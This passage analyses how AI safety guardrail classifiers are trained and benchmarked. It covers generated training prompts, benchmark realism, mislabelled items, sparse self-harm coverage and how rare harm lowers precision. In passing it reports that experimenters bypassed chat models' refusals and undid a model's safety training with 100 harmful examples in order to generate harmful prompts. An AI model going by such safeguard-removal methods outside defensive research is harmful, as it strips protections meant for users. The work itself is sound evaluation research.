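Differences between evaluations can easily exceed effects of this size. For OpenAI's Moderation API on ToxicChat, Rao and colleagues report an F1 of 25.4%, Lee and colleagues 44.8%, and Islam and colleagues 61.4%. Different thresholds, updates to the service and different versions of ToxicChat could all have contributed. A comparison within one paper that changes only the training data is much more trustworthy than a comparison of F1 scores from separate papers.

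### Does the generator need minimal safety tuning?

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with six generators, including a base model and a model whose safety training had been undone with 100 harmful examples. They bypassed the ordinary models' refusals without retraining them, which raised Gemma's compliance from 13% to 97% of requests. The first two columns of figures are averages over the four test sets.

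| Source of added prompts | Type of model | Average F1 | Average area | ToxicChat area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.727 | 0.796 | 0.684 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | Ordinary chat model | 0.736 | 0.836 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Ordinary chat model | 0.735 | 0.819 | 0.714 |
| Phi 3.5 3.8B | Ordinary chat model | 0.730 | 0.822 | 0.718 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 Instruct | Lightly tuned chat model | 0.734 | 0.821 | 0.708 |
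| Llama 3.1 8B | Base model | 0.735 | 0.812 | 0.659 |
| Llama 2 7B | Safety training undone | 0.739 | 0.821 | 0.705 |

The models with minimal safety tuning had no clear advantage. Data from the altered Llama 2 led to the best average F1, by 0.3 points, but data from Gemma, the smallest model and an ordinary chat model, led to the best ranking. Data from all six generators improved both averages. Once a model complied, its safety training seems to have had little effect on how useful its prompts were.

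The two Llama 3.1 models come closest to a controlled comparison. Their averages are similar, but on ToxicChat the base model's prompts made the classifier's ranking worse than using no generated data, while the chat model's prompts improved it. This counts against the idea that a base model writes more like real users because it wasn't trained to be polite. But the base model also lacked instruction tuning, so it may have been worse at following the request.

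This is good evidence that a builder does not always need an uncensored model to generate harmful prompts, but the set-up may have hidden some differences between the generators. Each generator saw examples from WildGuardMix, which could have made their prompts more alike. Llama Guard 3 then relabelled everything, so if a generator wrote a harmless prompt when asked for a harmful one, that prompt would not have been marked as harmful in the training data. A generator that writes milder prompts than requested would be a bigger problem for a builder who keeps the requested labels without checking them.

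Lee and colleagues also used a model with its safety training undone to write the harmful responses in every version, so the experiment compares only the models that wrote the prompts. Their instructions asked for a prompt that would elicit offensive content, without naming particular harms. When asked for the most serious material, such as encouragement of suicide or the sexual abuse of children, ordinary models might still refuse or write something milder, and these average scores would not show the resulting gaps.

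## Do the benchmarks represent the harms real users meet?

Guardrail builders report most of their results on the same few test sets. Only one of the seven below consists of messages that people typed to a chatbot for their own purposes. The others contain text from language models, requests that people wrote as tests, or text from the web.

| Test set | Who or what wrote the text | Who labelled it | Share harmful | Training split in common use? |
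|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Users of a public chatbot demo | Four researchers | 7.1% overall, 12.7% in the usual test portion | Yes |
| OpenAI Moderation | Authors of web pages, and language models | OpenAI's annotators | 31% | No such split |
| WildGuardTest | Language models | Three annotators per item | 44–46% of prompts | Yes |
| Aegis 2.0 | Mostly people testing chatbots (prompts), language models (responses) | At least three annotators per item, with language models for some responses | About 52% | Yes |
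| HarmBench | Requests compiled to test chatbots, and chatbots' responses | Prompts are harmful by design | 100% of prompts, 45% of responses | No such split |
| BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B, an early chat model (responses) | People | 57% of responses | Yes |
| SimpleSafetyTests | The researchers who built it | Harmful by design | 100% | No such split |

Most of these counts come from Rao and colleagues, who tested WildGuard on nearly all of the sets. The count for their own WildGuardTest is a range because they give two totals for its harmful prompts, 754 and 810. The figure for Aegis 2.0 is inferred from the accuracy, precision and recall that *Shieldstral* reports on validation data from that source. Those three values are consistent only if about 52% of the items are harmful.

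### Organic text and held-out text

Who wrote a test set's text, and why, determines whether it is organic. Whether it is also held out depends on the guardrail's training data. ToxicChat is organic, but it is not held out for a guardrail trained on the other half of the dataset. HarmBench has no training split, so it is usually held out, but it is not organic because nobody typed its requests during ordinary use.

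OpenAI Moderation is only partly organic. Markov and colleagues took its 1,680 texts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from language models. They left out production messages for privacy and legal reasons. Guardrail papers usually list the set under "prompts", but text from a web page is not a request to a chatbot, and a guardrail could handle one well and the other badly.

Aegis 2.0 is mainly red-team data. Ghosh and colleagues drew its prompts from four collections. The closest to real user prompts is a set of jailbreaks that other researchers found circulating online, which people had written to get something from a chatbot rather than to build a dataset.

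Machine-written text is less of a problem for responses, because a guardrail that checks a chatbot's answers receives only machine-written answers. BeaverTails is realistic in that respect. But its responses come from Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, and a current assistant probably words a harmful answer differently.

A held-out test set can still closely resemble a guardrail's training data. WildGuard's training data includes all 3,099 prompts in the training split of the first Aegis dataset. On that dataset's test split, WildGuard had an F1 of 89.4%, nearly five points above any other guardrail that Rao and colleagues tried. Ghosh and colleagues measured its F1 at 81.9% on Aegis 2.0. The second version covers more kinds of harm, so training on the first version may explain only part of the difference.

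ToxicChat has a similar link to WildGuard's training data. LMSYS hosted the demo that ToxicChat's prompts came from, and it also published one of the two chat-log collections in that training data. The prompts may not overlap at all, but they come from much the same kind of user.

The labels on those chat logs may also be unreliable. Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's Moderation API to decide which of the real prompts were harmful, and on ToxicChat in 2023 the API missed 88% of the toxic messages. If the API misses a kind of harm, that harm is either left out of the harmful examples or added to the training data labeled as harmless.

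### Test sets with no harmless text

SimpleSafetyTests, like HarmBench's prompts, contains no harmless text. Including these two sets affects the averages that papers use to rank guardrails.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a very small guardrail from Fastino Labs and compares it with six larger ones on five sets of prompts. The table gives the published averages (F1, in per cent) and the averages over the three sets that contain harmless text: OpenAI Moderation, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest.

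| Guardrail | All five sets | Three sets with harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 89.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.7 | 81.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 88.0 | 80.6 |
| GLiGuard 0.3B | 87.7 | 80.6 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 82.5 | 72.4 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 69.6 | 68.8 |

NVIDIA's NemoGuard moves from fifth place to first, so the ranking depends on how much weight the harmless text gets. This does not make NemoGuard the best guardrail, because its low score on HarmBench reflects harmful requests that it missed, and NVIDIA trained it on Aegis 2.0, so one of the three remaining sets is not held out.

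The choice of test sets also influenced how GLiGuard works. The model gives an overall verdict and separately predicts a category of harm. Zaratiana and colleagues compared using the verdict alone with a rule that flags a prompt if either prediction indicates harm. The rule raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.2 on HarmBench. It lowered F1 by 4.0 points on OpenAI Moderation and 0.5 on Aegis 2.0, and made almost no difference on WildGuardTest. They made the rule the default because it raised the average across the five sets by 0.7 points.

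On the three sets with harmless text, the average fell by about 1.5 points. An operator whose traffic is nearly all harmless would probably want to switch the rule off.

ToxicChat is not among the five sets, so the average for prompts includes no real messages to chatbots.

### ToxicChat and the step from social media to chat

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the *ToxicChat* dataset because most toxicity detectors had been trained on social media data. People mostly state their views on social media, but they ask chatbots questions and give them instructions, and a toxic instruction can look polite.

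The messages come from a public demo of the Vicuna chatbot between March 30 and April 12, 2023. The operators told users that their messages might be published. Four researchers did the labelling themselves, partly to avoid sending possibly personal messages to outside annotators. To save work, they first ran most of the messages through Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and treated anything with a very low score as harmless. In a trial, this filter missed one of 48 toxic messages. Lin and colleagues tested detectors only on the human-labelled part, so the test messages include a higher share of harmful ones than the full dataset.

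Existing tools missed most toxic text. OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 84.3% but a recall of only 11.7%, and Perspective's recall was 2.7%. Lin and colleagues found that higher scores generally went with more toxic text, but recall was low partly because the usual thresholds were poorly chosen.

They then trained the same small model, RoBERTa, on several older datasets and on ToxicChat. The table shows some of the results on ToxicChat's test half, as percentages averaged over five runs.

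| Training data | Kind of text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Online comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written statements about groups | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
| RealToxicPrompts | Fragments of web text | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| ConvAbuse | Conversations with earlier chatbots | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| Six older datasets combined | Mixed | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
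| ToxicChat | Messages to a chatbot | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

The best of the older datasets, made of conversations with chatbots, was still 20 points behind. Combining all six did not help. ToxiGen, which a language model wrote, did about as well as Jigsaw's human-written comments. In this experiment, whether the text came from people talking to a chatbot mattered more to its usefulness as training data than whether people wrote it.

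Some of the gap comes from jailbreaks, a type of harm that social media lacks. They make up about a quarter of ToxicChat's toxic messages, and the classifier trained on Jigsaw caught only 4.7% of them. But jailbreaks do not explain most of the gap. If they also made up a quarter of the toxic messages in the test set, the classifier caught only roughly 24% of the rest.

Scores have improved since then, mainly for guardrails trained on ToxicChat. In Islam and colleagues' 2026 tests, LR-GUARD's F1 was 83.7% with ToxicChat's training data and about 70% without it. WildGuard scored 70.8% in 2024. So a 2026 guardrail that wasn't trained on ToxicChat does about as well on it as RoBERTa did in 2023 after training on it. These comparisons are approximate because the papers use different portions of the test data.

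ToxicChat is a narrow sample of real use. It covers two weeks on one research demo, keeps only the first message of each conversation, and is more than 99% English. Lin and colleagues removed messages they considered uninformative or noisy, and they acknowledge that busier services such as ChatGPT would better represent chatbot users. A guardrail that does well on ToxicChat has handled real messages from 2023, but not long conversations, other languages or the documents people paste into assistants.

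### Doubtful labels

Zaratiana and colleagues read a sample of GLiGuard's errors and concluded that many were errors in the benchmarks. For example, GLiGuard flagged the prompt "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?", which the benchmark marks as safe. A benchmark marks a request for the driver's licence number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional hobbit, as unsafe.

In Aegis 2.0, many of the prompts labeled unsafe that GLiGuard missed were short fragments such as "Yes, that is the one" and "Are you doing well today?" Annotators probably judged each conversation as a whole, so a harmless-looking reply in a conversation about buying a weapon would be labeled unsafe. A guardrail that sees only the fragment can classify it correctly only by luck, and one trained on such fragments may learn to flag small talk.

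Aegis 2.0 also has a third label, "needs caution", for ambiguous text. Ghosh and colleagues counted these items as safe in their experiments, but they designed the label so that a stricter operator could count them as unsafe. Two teams could therefore use the same dataset but count different answers as correct.

The error analysis is good evidence that some labels are wrong, but it doesn't show how many, because Zaratiana and colleagues give no counts. They were also judging their own model, and they looked only at cases where it disagreed with the benchmark. If GLiGuard makes the same mistake as an annotator, its wrong answer is scored as correct, so mislabelled items can raise a score as well as lower it.

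Wrong labels distort test scores much more when harm is rare. Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of all examples, in both directions, and a perfect guardrail is then scored against those labels.

| 10,000 messages | Harmful ones labelled harmless | Harmless ones labelled harmful | F1 of a perfect guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 harmful | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 700 harmful | 14 | 186 | 87.3% |

With 700 harmful messages, the 186 harmless ones mislabeled as harmful make up more than a fifth of all messages labeled harmful. A perfect guardrail would correctly let all 186 through, but each would count as a miss. A realistic test set therefore needs more accurate labels than a balanced one.

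Agreement between annotators can hide this. Lin and colleagues report 96.1% agreement in their trial, where about 7% of messages were toxic. Two annotators who each marked 7% of messages as toxic at random would agree 87% of the time. Markov and colleagues noticed the same problem and switched from auditing random samples to auditing text that annotators had marked as undesired and text that the classifier scored above 50%.

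WildGuardTest reports agreement between annotators as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.55 for whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether a response was. Agreement was therefore moderate, even though the annotators had written definitions to follow. Small differences between guardrails on such a test may reflect how each one classifies disputed cases.

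### Public prompts and new ones

Public benchmarks can also leak into training data, which inflates scores on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets correctly but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones.

Young considers leaked training data a possible cause, but the two sets of prompts differ in other ways. The new prompts are of a different kind, and might be harder for a guardrail even if it had never trained on the public ones. Also, about 40% of the public prompts appear to be harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guardrail that never flagged anything would therefore score more than 30 points lower on the new prompts, without having memorised any of the public ones.

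A fairer test would use new prompts with the same mix of types as the public ones. A large drop in performance on those would be much harder to explain without memorisation.

### How little the benchmarks cover self-harm

The benchmarks contain hardly any examples of some harms. WildGuardTest has 47 harmful prompts in its category for mental health and over-reliance on AI, all machine-written. If a guardrail caught 42 of them, its measured recall would be 89%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 95%. Ghosh and colleagues analysed the topics in the larger WildGuardMix dataset and found that suicide and self-harm were poorly represented there too. Only ten of Young's new prompts are about mental health.

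ToxicChat does not show a guardrail's recall on self-harm either, because its labels do not record the type of harm. Even if they did, its 10,166 messages would include only about nine self-harm cases, assuming self-harm is as rare there as in OpenAI's random production sample (0.09%).

It is also unclear what a guardrail should do with such messages. Every wrongly passed text that GLiGuard's developers examined in OpenAI Moderation was a first-person account of an accident, a sports injury or past self-harm. Zaratiana and colleagues argue that whether to call these unsafe is a policy decision. A single "unsafe" label covers both a person describing past self-harm and a person asking how to do it, though they need different responses. The first may need a careful answer, and blocking the message could make things worse.

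Mistral trained Shieldstral with one category for suicide and self-harm and another for people who need support. But Mistral's own test set has a category for "suicide promotion" and none for someone in distress. Shieldstral's F1 of 91.1% on suicide promotion therefore measures how well it recognises machine-written text that encourages suicide, not how well it recognises a user in danger.

Of the twelve people who labelled Aegis 2.0, eight had a background in creative writing and four in engineering, and all lived in the United States. They had training and written guidelines, but clinicians train for years to judge risk in a message about despair. A better test would use real conversations, have clinicians label them with the earlier messages in view, and score requests for methods separately from expressions of distress.

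### When harm is rare

Even a benchmark with realistic text and correct labels can give the wrong impression of a guardrail in use if it contains too much harm. Precision depends on prevalence:

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies this to one guardrail, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, as it processes 100,000 messages.

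| Share harmful | Where such a share occurs | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Balanced benchmark | 45,000 | 1,000 | 97.8% |
| 7.1% | ToxicChat as a whole | 6,390 | 1,858 | 77.5% |
| 3.4% | OpenAI's random production sample, all categories | 3,060 | 1,932 | 61.3% |
| 0.5% | Invented example | 450 | 1,990 | 18.4% |
| 0.09% | Self-harm in the same OpenAI sample | 81 | 1,998 | 3.9% |

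If a company blocked every flagged message at a prevalence of 0.5%, more than four in five of the blocked messages would be harmless. For half the flags to be right at that prevalence, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.45%. For self-harm, it would have to fall to about 0.08%, or fewer than one in 1,200 harmless messages.

The benchmarks are too small to measure rates that low. WildGuardTest has about 946 harmless prompts. If a guardrail flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, only about a fifth of its flags for self-harm would be right. When Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard as a filter in a simulated chat, the share of harmless prompts that went unanswered rose from zero to 0.4%, which is one prompt out of 250.

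False positive rates may also be higher on benchmarks than in real use. Many of the harmless prompts in WildGuardTest are designed to resemble harmful ones, and half of its harmless prompts use the wording of jailbreaks. Ordinary traffic contains far more requests for recipes and spreadsheet help, which few guardrails would flag.

An operator can get a better estimate of a guardrail's false positive rate from live traffic without labelling anything. If the guardrail flags 0.6% of all messages and nearly all traffic is harmless, the rate cannot be much above 0.6%, even if every flag is wrong. If reviewers then read a sample of the flagged messages and find that half were flagged correctly, the rate is about 0.3%. This works however the builder made the training data, so it would be a simple way to compare guardrails trained on generated and real text.

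Recall is much harder to measure this way because the missed messages are scattered among the unflagged ones. If 0.5% of messages are harmful and recall is 90%, about one in 2,000 unflagged messages is harmful. Reviewers would have to read about 20,000 unflagged messages to find ten harmful ones, and more than 100,000 to find ten involving self-harm, which occurs in 0.09% of messages.
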